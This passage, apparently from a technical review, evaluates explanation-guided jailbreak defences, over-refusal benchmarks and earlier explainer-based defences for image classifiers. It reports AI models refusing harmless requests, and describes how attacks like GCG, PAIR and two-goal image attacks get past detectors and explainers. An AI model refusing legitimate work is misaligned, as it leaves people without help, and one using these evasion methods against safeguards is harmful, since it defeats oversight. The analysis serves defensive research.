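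GreedyEC runs the filter on the prompt with each token removed in turn, then deletes the token whose removal most raises the score for "harmful". It repeats this on the shortened prompt and rejects the prompt as soon as "harmful" scores higher than "safe". This is feature ablation with the scores recomputed after every deletion. With nine rounds, it detected more than 94% of attacks that used adversarial strings of up to 20 tokens, and it misclassified fewer than 4% of harmless prompts. The defender does not need to know where the string is. Nine rounds on a 36-token prompt take 288 filter runs, which took less than 0.06 seconds.

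GradEC instead multiplies each token's embedding by a weight between 0 and 1, using gradients to find weights that make the filter label the prompt harmful. Token Highlighter scales embeddings in a similar way, but GradEC adjusts each weight separately over many steps. After 100 steps, GradEC detected 76% of attacks with 20-token strings, fewer than the simpler method did.

### One scored deletion, checked by a filter

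In *Explain-Delete-Defend*, Djema and colleagues tried to replace the search with a single deletion step. Their Method A uses the same DistilBERT filter as Kumar and colleagues. If the filter accepts a prompt, the defence scores each token's contribution to the "safe" verdict, deletes a fixed share of the tokens, highest-scoring first, and runs the filter once more. If the filter flags the shortened prompt, the defence rejects the original.

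Tests of this defence used AdvBench requests with GCG strings of up to 20 tokens. With SHAP as the explainer, detection reached about 75% for the longest strings, but only when the defence deleted about 55% of the tokens. When it deleted a quarter or less, detection fell below 40% for strings of eight or more tokens. With feature ablation, detection never rose much above 30%.

Djema and colleagues conclude that about half the prompt must be deleted before the filter recognises what remains as harmful. This is largely due to the length of the test prompts. A 20-token string makes up 56% of a 36-token prompt, so a defence that deletes less than that cannot remove the whole string, however good its ranking. With an eight-token string, the prompt has about 24 tokens, and deleting a quarter of them can remove up to six of the string's eight. The right share therefore depends on the length of the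 string, which a defender does not know in advance. Deleting too much also damages the request. With a four-token string, deleting 55% removes at least seven of the request's 16 tokens, and the filter has to recognise the harm in what is left. Above 65%, detection fell again, partly because the remaining fragment was sometimes harmless. In early tests, another filter, based on RoBERTa, needed about 10 percentage points more deletion.

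Deleting all the flagged tokens at once is probably the larger weakness. GreedyEC and the ablation version of Method A score tokens in nearly the same way, on the same filter and against the same kind of attack. GreedyEC recomputes the scores as it deletes tokens, and it detected more than 94% of attacks after nine deletions. Method A scores tokens only once, and it detected about 30% after deleting up to twice as many. The comparison is loose because the two groups generated their attack strings separately, but the result fits the earlier three-part example, where a single round of ablation missed both parts that mattered. Djema and colleagues compare Method A with RandEC, not GreedyEC. RandEC detected over 90% of attacks by checking 30% of the shortened prompts.

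The saving in computation is also doubtful, because SHAP must run the filter many times to score the tokens. When the added string is at the end of the prompt, erase-and-check runs the filter only 21 times to check up to 20 deletions, fewer than SHAP needs for one random ordering of 36 tokens. Method A could save time when an attacker can scatter the added tokens and the full search is impossible, but Djema and colleagues tested only strings at the end. They acknowledge that scattered tokens might break their assumption that a few top-scoring tokens are responsible for the attack.

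### One scored deletion, answered by the model

Method B, which has no filter, computes SHAP scores on the answering model, Vicuna-7B, deletes the top-scoring tokens and has the model answer what remains. Djema and colleagues again used GCG strings, and a Llama 3.3 model judged the replies. Without deletion, all the replies were harmful. Deleting 5% of the tokens cut this to 20%, and deleting 20% cut it to about 5%. When 15% to 45% of the tokens were deleted, the rate stayed between 5% and 13%. It rose slightly when the deletions were large, which they attribute to gaps that distort the request and sometimes lead the model to improvise something harmful.

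They chose SHAP for Method B after comparing three explainers on 100 harmful requests, each followed by a 20-token GCG string. They report that, on average, SHAP ranked all 20 added tokens in the top 5%. This cannot be right for prompts this short. The top 5% of a 36-token prompt is two tokens, and a prompt would need 400 tokens for its top 5% to include 20.

The reported coverage also falls as the list gets longer, and for SHAP it is just above 70% when the list covers half the prompt. The share of the added tokens that an explainer has found cannot fall as the list grows, so the plot probably shows the share of listed tokens that belong to the string instead. This is an inference, but if it is right, SHAP's top two tokens nearly always came from the string, and so did about 13 of its top 18. That is a good ranking, though a random one would score 56% on the same measure. LIME did almost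 as well as SHAP.

The comparison also ranked tokens by the absolute size of their scores. Like gradient length, this ranking does not separate words that encourage agreement from words that discourage it.

Even with a modest SHAP ranking, deleting two of 36 tokens stopped four in five attacks. It is unclear how much of this was due to SHAP, because Djema and colleagues did not try deleting random tokens. In the Token Highlighter tests, weakening random tokens was enough to stop many GCG attacks.

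Djema and colleagues tested neither method on harmless prompts. For Method A, this leaves the false positive rate unknown, and a filter that flagged every shortened prompt would have scored 100% on their measure. For Method B the omission is worse, because the model answers the shortened prompt whether or not there was an attack. Take the question "How do I get red wine out of a white shirt?", and suppose the explainer flags "wine", "out" and "shirt", a quarter of the tokens. The model would have to answer "How do I get red of a white?" (The example is invented, but these are the words that most affect the answer, and an accurate explainer should flag them.)

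### Deleting a single word

Amara and colleagues ran a test with the random baseline that *Explain-Delete-Defend* lacks. They took 1,113 jailbreak prompts, all shorter than 60 tokens, from the safety benchmark Salad-Bench. They deleted one word from each prompt and gave the rest to Mistral-7B-Instruct. A separate model, MD-Judge, decided whether the reply was safe. They compared several ways of choosing which word to delete. TokenSHAP, an earlier method, estimates Shapley values for every token, while ConceptX scores only content words. In another version, GPT-4o mini named the word most responsible for the harmful answer.

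They also tried replacing the chosen word with its antonym instead of deleting it. The table gives the attack success rate for each method. The ConceptX row uses the best-performing version, which deletes words to compute its scores.

| How the word was chosen | Deleted | Replaced with an antonym |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| At random | 38.3% | 34.8% |
| TokenSHAP | 31.2% | 34.3% |
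| ConceptX | 24.2% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o mini's choice | 23.3% | 27.8% |

Having the model paraphrase the prompt gave 32.8%, and Self Reminder, the safety instructions described earlier, gave 22.3%. Neither defence involves choosing a word.

ConceptX lowered attack success by 22.1 percentage points, while deleting a random word lowered it by 8.0. More than a third of the improvement therefore came from damaging the prompt at all, and the explainer added at most the other 14.1 points. The random baseline picks from all tokens, so it often deletes a word such as "the", whereas ConceptX can pick only content words. A random choice among content words would have been a fairer comparison and would probably have narrowed the gap.

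The explainer clearly finds better words than chance does, but a defender can do about as well with simpler methods. GPT-4o mini did so with one question, which takes far less computation, and the safety reminder did so with no deletion. The differences are too small to rank the three, since ConceptX is separated from GPT-4o mini by about 10 prompts out of 1,113 and from the reminder by about 21. Amara and colleagues argue that ConceptX has other advantages, because its choices are transparent and reproducible. Those advantages are a stronger reason to use it for examining a model's behaviour than for protecting a chatbot.

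Replacing the flagged word worked less well than deleting it for every method except the random choice. Amara and colleagues explain that prompts usually express harm through nouns such as "drug", and few nouns have antonyms. When a noun had no antonym, they substituted a random word, which often left the harmful intent intact. With replacement, ConceptX was only four points better than the random choice.

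Their explanation also suggests why deletion works here. Removing the noun that names the drug leaves the model with nothing specific to help with, so the attack can fail even though the model never refuses. The deleted word is then a harmful word, not one that suppressed refusal. Deleting either kind of word can stop that particular answer, but deleting a harmful word depends on the prompt naming its subject only once, which is more likely in short prompts. An attacker can easily repeat the subject, and a 500-word role-play prompt will usually mention it several times anyway. Like Djema and colleagues, Amara and colleagues did not measure how deletion affects harmless requests in this test.

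### Disturbing the last word instead

The defences above look for important words anywhere in the prompt. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, compared several choices of token. They added noise to the embeddings of chosen tokens in successful jailbreak prompts and recorded whether the model then refused, answered as before or wrote gibberish. For each prompt they tried about 1,200 noise strengths, from −30 to 30 in steps of 0.05. They used prompts from five attacks, including GCG and PAIR, on models from the Llama, Vicuna and Qwen families.

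Lin and colleagues tried disturbing four choices of token: the last token of the prompt, the three words that a language model judged most harmful, the words that set up a fictional scene, and random tokens. Disturbing the last token made the model refuse at more noise settings than any other choice. The scene-setting words did slightly better than the harmful ones, which did about as well as random tokens. The results appear only as coloured bars, so the size of these differences is hard to judge. Lin and colleagues conclude that a few isolated keywords cannot explain a jailbreak's success.

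The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a language model picked the harmful and fictional words by their meaning, and no explainer was involved. Since people are bad at guessing which words suppress refusal, a language model may be bad at it too. The result is evidence against choosing words because they look harmful, but it doesn't show whether an explainer would have found better ones.

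Lin and colleagues explain the last token's role by saying that it summarises everything before it. But they added the noise to its embedding, which represents only the token itself. The model builds the summary at that position in later layers, so the noise probably works by disturbing that process. For GCG, a simpler explanation is possible, because the last token is part of the string the attack adds, so the noise may disrupt the attack directly.

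They turned the finding into a detector that adds noise to the embeddings of the last token and some random ones, and treats a prompt as a jailbreak if any of these changes makes the model refuse. They left out the harmful words because these were no better than random tokens and took extra work to identify. The noise often has the effect of replacing a word. In Llama-2 and Vicuna, the vocabulary token nearest to a successfully altered embedding was one of three odd tokens in about 90% of cases.

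This made it possible to build a version for closed models that works by replacing words. It searches for disturbances on an open model, converts them to the nearest words, and sends the altered prompts to the closed model to see whether it refuses. With several altered prompts per input, it detected 71% of PAIR prompts on GPT-4.1 and 83% on Gemini-2.5. With one altered prompt per input, it detected only 33% on GPT-4.1 and 27% on Gemini-2.5.

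When the detector could add noise directly, it caught at least 87% of the prompts from GCG, PAIR and two other attacks on each of three models, but only 52% to 68% of those from AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer program that builds a library of attack strategies. It falsely flagged at most 2% of ordinary instructions. Vicuna-13B's accuracy on an instruction-following test stayed at 47.0% with the detector but fell to 26.3% with erase-and-check. The detector does add computation for ordinary users. The search stops as soon as the model refuses a jailbreak prompt, but a harmless prompt normally uses the whole search budget, and the detector needed about 50 tries to reach a detection rate of 90%.

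Other experiments suggest that earlier tokens can matter more than the last one. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) replaces a model's internal states at selected tokens and layers to see where this restores refusal. With windows of one to three tokens, replacements centred on the point where the harmful idea appears restored refusal more often than replacements at the final token, with peak rates above 0.6 and near 0.3 respectively. With a six-token window, the final position did slightly better, but the test prompts were short, so a window covering the last six tokens often included the harmful words as well.

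Kumar and Ahuja's search for minimal changes favoured punctuation and chat markers in later layers but showed no strong preference for any position in early layers. They suggest that the user's words mostly determine the refusal signal in early layers, and that influence shifts towards the markers after the message in the middle layers. If so, the most important token depends on the layer where one intervenes.

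Deleting text is cruder than either kind of experiment. If the last position matters because the model gathers information about the prompt there, deleting the last word shifts that role to the word before it. If refusal starts to form where the harmful idea appears, deleting the harmful words removes the place where that would have happened.

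## Measuring the harm to ordinary requests

A defence that reacts to particular words can hurt people who use those words for ordinary reasons. A programmer may ask how to kill a Python process, and a chemistry student may ask what sarin is made of. These users get a refusal if the defence raises an alarm, and may get an answer to a different question if it edits the prompt and lets the model answer. Neither harm affects the attack success rate, and a defence that refused every prompt would bring that rate to zero.

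### Why harmless wording leads to refusals

Safety training can tie harmless wording to refusal, so that models wrongly refuse harmless requests. To test this, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harm from training prompts and keep the rest. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet legally. They then took a Llama 3 model that no longer had its original safety training and trained it to refuse the harmful versions. Its refusal rate on the cleaned-up versions rose from 3.6% to 100%. When the training also included ordinary instructions with helpful answers, the model still refused 71.4% of the cleaned-up versions. Refusals became rarer as the wording moved further from the original. A defender who looks only for alarming words would miss many of the causes of wrongful refusals.

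Safety filters learn similar shortcuts. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words that are common in prompt injections, such as "ignore". *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested several filters on these prompts. LakeraGuard rejected 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts but 58.5% of those with trigger words, and ProtectAIv2 rejected 13.8% and 53.9%. Removing the trigger words lowered ProtectAIv2's rate to 23.8%, but LakeraGuard's only to 47.7%. The words therefore account for about three quarters of ProtectAIv2's increase and about a fifth of LakeraGuard's. The rest probably comes from other differences between the two sets of prompts, so a fair test should change only the trigger words.

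The number of trigger words also matters. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the filter Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of harmless prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three.

These errors mostly affect people whose work involves the words that trigger them. In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), a model trained to resist prompt injection refused about 70% of 61 harmless samples, including documentation on how to ignore whitespace when comparing files. Explaining the purpose of a request may not help, since *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that small models sometimes refused more questions about criminal law when the prompt stated a legal authority for asking.

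### XSTest and OR-Bench

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, 25 of each of ten types, including words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), figures of speech, video games and historical events. It also contains 200 harmful counterparts, written with as few changes as possible, so that "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". Without the counterparts, a model that answers everything would score perfectly. They are also a good test of word-level defences, which may flag "kill" in both versions.

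Röttger and colleagues labelled each reply by hand as an answer, a refusal or a partial refusal. A partial refusal might warn against killing time at the airport, then suggest ways to pass it. Llama-2-70B, with its original system prompt, refused 38% of the harmless questions and partially refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, these figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. Meta's researchers dropped the system prompt after this and other criticism.

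Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) considered XSTest too easy for newer models and used language models to write a new benchmark, *OR-Bench*. One model wrote harmful prompts and rewrote each as five harmless ones, and three others voted on whether the rewrites were safe. The benchmark has 80,000 of these prompts in ten categories. A harder set contains about 1,000 prompts that several leading models refused, and another 600 prompts are harmful.

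The voting missed some harmful prompts. From a comparison with expert labels, Cui and colleagues estimate that these make up about 1.8% of the large set. The share is probably higher in the hard set, because choosing prompts that models refuse also selects those that should be refused. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) sensibly uses a subset of 962 OR-Bench prompts that people filtered by hand.

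Cui and colleagues found that, across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89). When they added published jailbreak defences to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3-70B, most of the defences increased both kinds of refusal.

XSTest remains useful for judging a defence even if the undefended model does well on it. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals on XSTest rose sharply under erase-and-check.

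### The XSB study

*Beyond Over-Refusal* applies explainers to wrongful refusals. Its test set, the Exaggerated Safety Benchmark (XSB), has 340 harmless and 240 harmful prompts of 12 types. Language models drafted the prompts, and the researchers corrected them and marked the words that might cause a refusal, called "Focus" words. New types include role-play, strong emotion and harmless tasks involving alarming text, such as translating "How to make a bomb" into Spanish.

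DeepSeek-R1 fully or partially refused 3.9% of the harmless prompts and Llama-3.3 refused 5.4%. Both refused fewer of the harmful prompts than Qwen2-VL, a model for text and images that also refused the most harmless ones. (The paper's text gives Qwen2-VL's rate on harmless prompts as 57.2%, but its breakdown by type gives 27.4%.)

A second set, MS-XSB, puts 600 prompts into 30 conversations, each with a scenario that makes its 20 prompts harmless. DeepSeek-R1 fully answered an average of 70% of prompts over the first five turns and 56% over all 20. According to the paper, the model received the scenario only on the first turn and afterwards saw just its own last few replies. The decline may therefore reflect missing information as well as excessive caution. A word-level defence that scores only the latest message would also lack this context.

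In the comparison of explainers mentioned earlier, SHAP matched the marked words in 82% of cases, integrated gradients in 76% and feature ablation in 71%. The paper describes this measure only as a token-level match and gives no random baseline. If it counts every correctly labelled token, an explainer that flagged nothing would also score well on prompts with one marked word. People marked the words they expected to cause a refusal, so agreement with those marks is weaker evidence than changing the words and rerunning the model.

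The researchers tried three ways to reduce wrongful refusals, all based on the words SHAP flagged. One told the model to ignore those words. Another had a language model rephrase the prompt to avoid them. The third, attention steering, reduced the model's attention to them and slightly lowered the probabilities of some output tokens. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmless prompts answered, then the percentage of harmful prompts answered.

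| Model | No change | Ignore the words | Rephrasing | Attention steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 94.0, 39.0 | 95.4, 40.5 | 97.9, 43.2 | 96.8, 50.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 86.8, 28.5 | 92.1, 30.5 | 97.5, 32.0 | 96.4, 44.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 88.4, 65.0 | 91.5, 68.5 | 96.8, 68.0 | 93.6, 78.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.6, 68.5 | 93.0, 71.0 | 98.7, 70.0 | 96.0, 71.5 |

Every method made every model answer more harmless prompts and more harmful ones. Attention steering performed worst, raising compliance with harmful prompts by 10.8 points on average and with harmless ones by only 5.5. Rephrasing did better on both measures for all four models, with average rises of 3.1 points on harmful prompts and 7.5 on harmless ones. Some differences are small, since two points on the harmful set is about five prompts. The unmodified models also answered a surprisingly large share of the harmful prompts,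 so some of those prompts may be mild.

The same scores can therefore help make a model refuse less as well as protect it. SHAP identifies the words that cause a refusal, but its scores don't show whether the refusal is justified. Reducing the influence of the word "bomb" on refusals helps a history student, but it also helps someone who wants to build a bomb.

Token Highlighter runs the same risk on plain harmful requests, because its unsigned scores can flag the words that make a model refuse.

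Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita lowered refusal of harmless OR-Bench prompts by 5 to 29 points across eight models by replacing a single word with a synonym. Replacing a word that had little effect lowered it by 1 to 5 points. On harmful prompts, refusal fell by 8 to 23 points, but a safety filter's harm score for the replies rose by at most 0.04. Many of the new replies may therefore have contained little harmful content, so refusal and harm need to be measured separately.

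Some methods avoid most of the trade-off between refusing malicious prompts and answering harmless ones. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) adjusts the probabilities of refusal tokens as the model generates its response. On average over five datasets, this cut refusals of harmless prompts by 10.35% and raised refusals of malicious ones by 0.13%.

### Setting a threshold

A defence that raises alarms needs a threshold, usually chosen by deciding how many false positives are acceptable. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues scored 200 ordinary harmless prompts with each detector and set its threshold so that about 5%, or ten, of them would trigger an alarm. They then measured detection on separate prompts.

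To find the share of alarms that are real, suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 0.1% are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary prompts.

- Of the 1,000 attacks, it catches 950 and misses 50.
- Of the 999,000 harmless prompts, it flags 49,950.
- Of the 50,900 alarms, 950 are real, which is 1.9%.

The general formula for the share of alarms that are real, with *p* as the share of prompts that are attacks, is

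precision = p × TPR ÷ [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR],

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Tests often use equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did. With *p* at 0.5, the same detector has a precision of 95%, which says little about a service where attacks are rare.

If detection stayed at 95%, lowering the false positive rate would change the result as follows.

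| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 48.7% |

In practice, a threshold that allows fewer false alarms misses more attacks and takes more data to set. With 200 harmless prompts, one false alarm is a rate of 0.5%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, a defender would need about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

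How the system responds to an alarm matters as much as how many alarms it raises. Refusing 49,950 harmless prompts a day would drive users away, but sending them to a slower and more accurate check might be acceptable. The second check should not rely on the same words as the first, or it will repeat many of its mistakes.

An average false positive rate can also hide which requests get refused. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested detectors with thresholds set to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, and the detectors flagged between 2% and 55% of harmless OR-Bench prompts. Suppose that 1% of a service's harmless prompts contain alarming words, and that a detector flags 55% of these and 5% of the rest. Its overall false positive rate is 5.5%, only slightly above 5%, although the service refuses more than half of the sensitive but legitimate questions.

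### What to report about a defence

Besides attack success, anyone testing an explanation-guided defence should report four things:

1. The quality of answers to harmless prompts, with and without the defence. This is essential for defences such as Token Highlighter, which edits every prompt and never raises an alarm. Refusal rates alone can miss part of the loss. When Li and colleagues put two exam questions in each prompt, a defence against prompt injection lowered Llama 3's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 65.0% to 42.2%, but refusals rose by only 16.6 points.
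2. False positives on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, next to the undefended model's refusal rate on the same prompts. The report should also give the refusal rate on plain harmful requests, to show whether the defence has loosened the model.
3. Running time on harmless prompts of realistic length, including every run the explainer needs. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so timings on attacks can mislead, especially for detectors that stop as soon as they find one. At a million prompts a day, two extra seconds each would keep 23 processors busy around the clock.
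4. A random-word baseline that changes the same number of words in the same way. In the tests by Amara and colleagues, replacing the word that TokenSHAP chose worked hardly better than replacing a random one. The baseline should cover harmless prompts too, because an explainer's choices can reduce answer quality more than random ones, as Token Highlighter's did.

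## What happened to earlier defences built on explanations

Researchers used explanations to protect image classifiers before they used them to stop jailbreaks. The threat was the adversarial example, an image that an attacker has altered so slightly that people see no difference but the classifier mislabels it. In 2018, one group reported that explanations could expose such images, and another showed that an attacker could keep the explanations looking normal. Later tests mostly supported the second group's finding.

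### How AmI worked

In *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018), Tao, Ma and colleagues reasoned that a face-recognition network normally identifies people by features that humans also use, such as the eyes and nose. An altered photograph shows the same eyes and nose, so if the network now names a different person, it must be relying on something else. Their detector, AmI, checks for this in VGG-Face, a widely used network.

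1. It finds the neurons tied to the left eye, right eye, nose and mouth. For the nose, it gives one face the noses of other people and notes which neurons change most. It then copies the original nose onto other faces and notes which neurons change least. The neurons on both lists are the nose's "witnesses".
2. It makes a second version of the network that strengthens the witnesses and weakens other highly active neurons.
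3. It runs each photograph through both versions and rejects the photograph if they name different people.

Tao and colleagues found the witnesses using ten photographs and no examples of attacks. They then tested AmI against seven kinds of attack. It caught 94% of the altered images on average and wrongly rejected 9.91% of unaltered photographs. Feature squeezing, a competing method that simplifies the image and checks whether the label changes, caught 55% and wrongly rejected 23.32%.

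One of their checks casts doubt on the role of the witnesses. When they left out all the nose witnesses, detection fell by at most seven percentage points on any attack, though false positives rose to 27.41%. Tao and colleagues took this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that much of the detection came from disturbing the network at all, whichever neurons AmI picked. A version that strengthened randomly chosen neurons would have helped to settle this, but they did not report one.

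### Carlini's test

In *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, Carlini (2019) concluded that AmI is not robust. He tested untargeted attacks, in which any wrong name counts as a success. He altered photographs to fool the original network, ignoring the defence, and then checked whether the result happened to fool both versions of the network in the same way. If it did not, he tried again. He always succeeded eventually, after a median of 25 attempts, so he put AmI's detection rate at 0%.

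He kept every change within a bound of 0.01, a third of what most earlier work allowed. Tao and colleagues had told him this figure privately, because their paper contained neither a bound nor a threat model (a statement of what the attacker knows and may do).

The figures of 94% and 0% are compatible because Tao and colleagues counted the altered images that AmI caught, while Carlini counted the photographs for which a persistent attacker eventually succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would mean that AmI stopped about 97% of single attempts. Carlini's measure is closer to a chatbot's situation, since users can usually send as many prompts as they like. Carlini also expected that an attack designed around AmI would need far fewer attempts.

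### Rescuing AmI by changing a setting

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, traced much of AmI's behaviour to one setting, β, which the original paper had not defined. AmI multiplies the value of each witness neuron by

2.15 − exp(−x/β),

where *x* measures how far the value lies above a minimum. For a neuron with *x* = 3, the default β of 60 gives a factor of 1.20, and a β of 5 gives 1.60. A smaller β therefore changes the network more.

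With the default β, AmI caught 19% and 40% of images in two versions of an attack that adds a patch to the photograph, compared with the published 97% and 98%. Ma and colleagues matched the published figures exactly by choosing β separately for each attack. They used 8 for the patches, 12 and 14 for two other attacks, and 16.5 and 19 for two versions of an attack that adds glasses. A defender could not do this without knowing which attack was coming.

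They then repeated Carlini's attack. AmI detected none of the successful images at the default β and all of them when β was 5, so they concluded that it could still stop the attack. They also criticised Carlini for counting only the images that AmI missed. But Carlini was asking whether an attacker could get past the defence, so those were the relevant images.

The 2025 follow-up, Ma and Ye's *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, shows the downside of the smaller β. The table counts the images from their runs of Carlini's attack, including many that had failed to fool even the original network.

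| Original network | AmI | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right name | Accepted | 4,241 | 437 |
| Right name | Rejected | 10 | 4,948 |
| Wrong name | Rejected | 10 | 1,320 |
| Wrong name | Accepted | 3 | 0 |

With β at 5, AmI caught every misclassified image but also rejected 92% of the images that the network had named correctly. These images had been slightly altered, so 92% is not exactly the false positive rate for ordinary photographs, but a system that rejects so many recognisable faces would be useless. Of the three assumptions, recovery failed, because the treatment that exposed attacks also changed the network's answers for nearly all the images it had named correctly.

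The two columns are not strictly comparable. β affects only the second version of the network, but the original network's error rate rose from 0.3% to 20%, so the runs must have covered different images. Ma and Ye also found that detection varied with the operating system and the software framework, though they tested only three or four images in each case.

### Keeping the explanation normal

The second group from 2018 looked at systems that show a person both a label and an explanation. For images, the explanation is usually a map of the regions that mattered most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, confirmed that ordinary adversarial images produce maps that look wrong, which is why explanations had seemed a promising defence. They then built an attack designed to produce both a label of the attacker's choice and a normal-looking map.

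The attack was tested on 1,000 images, two classifiers and four explainers. The first explainer uses the size of the gradient for each pixel, and the second, CAM, reads the classifier's last convolutional layer. MASK searches for a small region whose removal changes the prediction, and RTS is a separate network trained to predict such regions. The attack changed the label in 96% to 100% of cases. The table shows how far the explainers' maps for one of the classifiers, ResNet-50, moved from those of the unaltered images. Zero means no change.

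| Explainer | Attack ignores the explainer | Attack aims at this explainer | Attack aims at another explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09–0.12 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.17–0.34 |
| MASK | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.18–0.22 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.13–0.74 |

The attack also worked on a competition-winning model that sorts skin lesions into seven diseases. The maps for the misdiagnosed images looked the same as those for the originals.

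Zhang and colleagues attribute the attack's success to a gap between prediction and explanation. To test this, they gave the attack an arbitrary target map, a rectangle or circle at a random place in the image. The attack still changed the label at least 99% of the time, and the explainers produced maps close to the random shape. If an attacker can set the label and the explanation separately, the explanation cannot fully account for the label. They suggest that each explainer captures one aspect of the classifier's behaviour, which would also explain why a map that fools one explainer rarely fools another (last column of the table). A defence that acts on the highest-scoring parts of an input can therefore act on the wrong parts, because the attacker can change how the explainer ranks them.

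Feature squeezing, a second detector, caught between 75% and 99% of the two-goal images, depending on the explainer and how the detector simplified the image. When Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to feature squeezing as well, it caught between 3% and 52%, and the maps stayed about as normal as before.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values have one built-in limit, because their scores add up to the difference in output from a baseline. If *m* and *m\** are the scores for the original input *x* and the altered input *x\**, with the same baseline for both, then

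Σ |m\*ᵢ − mᵢ| ≥ |f(x\*) − f(x)|,

because the individual changes have to add up to at least the change in the total. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar bound for integrated gradients, using the original image as the baseline. An attacker therefore cannot move the output far without moving the scores. The bound gives little protection for images, though, because an attacker can spread the change thinly. Raising a probability by 0.9 in an image of 224 × 224 pixels requires an average change of only 0.00002 per pixel.

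They also retrained RTS on examples of the attack. The retrained explainer produced visibly different maps for attacked images and nearly the same maps as before for normal ones.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, obtained the same separation in data such as heart recordings. They also offer a reason why ordinary attacks disturb explanations. A one-step attack that changes every data point a little gives all of them some importance in the explanation, and they prove that, under certain conditions, the amount of importance outside any chosen region grows with the length of the recording. Such an attack isn't concentrated in a small part of the input, so the concentration assumption fails here too. An attacker who changes only a few connected stretches can avoid this spread, and Wang and colleagues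 conclude that a stable explanation is poor evidence that the classifier's decision is sound.

### When the model's owner is dishonest

In these image attacks, as in a jailbreak, the attacker controls only the input. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence (2023)* puts attacks that alter the model in a separate class, and *Fooling LIME and SHAP* describes one of these. The attacker is a company that wants to use a biased classifier for decisions such as bail or credit. A regulator can send cases to the classifier and run LIME or SHAP on its answers.

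Both explainers send the model altered copies of the data. In tables of personal data, these copies don't resemble real people's records, so the company can train a detector to recognise them. Its system applies the biased rule to real cases and a harmless rule to the altered copies, so the regulator's explanation describes the harmless rule.

The researchers built classifiers that decided only by race or gender, then used a rule based on one harmless feature to hide this. The table gives the share of test cases in which the harmless feature received the importance that should have gone to race or gender.

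| Data | Cases | Hidden feature | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (risk of reoffending) | 6,172 | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | Race | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Gender | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. With two harmless features instead of one, the attack pushed race out of first place in only 67% and 71% of cases on the first two datasets, because Shapley values must add up, which tends to spread the credit over several features. The classifiers disguised from SHAP also followed the company's biased rule less closely, agreeing with it on only 75% to 91% of real cases, compared with 100% for those built to fool LIME.

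A hostile user cannot use this trick, because it requires control over how the model answers. In a typical jailbreak defence, the same company runs the model and the explainer, so it has no reason to deceive itself. The trick would be a problem again if a customer or regulator used an explainer to check a vendor's model. For such an auditor, *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) separates the task of finding out whether a model uses the trick at all from that of finding out whether it did so in a particular case.

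Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, tried to repair the explainers by multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. In their replication on COMPAS, LIME resisted until the company's detector reached an F1 score of about 0.75 and then failed abruptly, while SHAP began to weaken at about 0.5 but declined slowly. SHLIME identified the bias more than 80% of the time until the detector reached about 0.75, roughly where LIME failed, and then declined more gradually than LIME.

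Even this may overstate the improvement, because Chauhan and colleagues used detectors trained to recognise the queries of LIME or SHAP alone. They acknowledge that a fair comparison needs a detector built for the combination. Multiplying the scores also creates a weakness. If the company fools LIME completely but not SHAP, race might score 0 with LIME and 0.4 with SHAP, while the harmless feature scores 0.4 with LIME and 0 with SHAP. Both products are zero, so the correct SHAP score is lost.

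### What carries over to text

The gap between prediction and explanation also exists in text classifiers. Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking interpretable NLP systems*, changed the labels that classifiers gave to texts while keeping the explanations similar, by altering two characters per text on average. They tried seven classifiers and three explainers, and their best success rate was 79% or 80% on each of three datasets. They needed only the label and explanation that the system displayed, and used the explanation to choose which words to alter. A jailbreak defence should therefore not show users which words it flagged.

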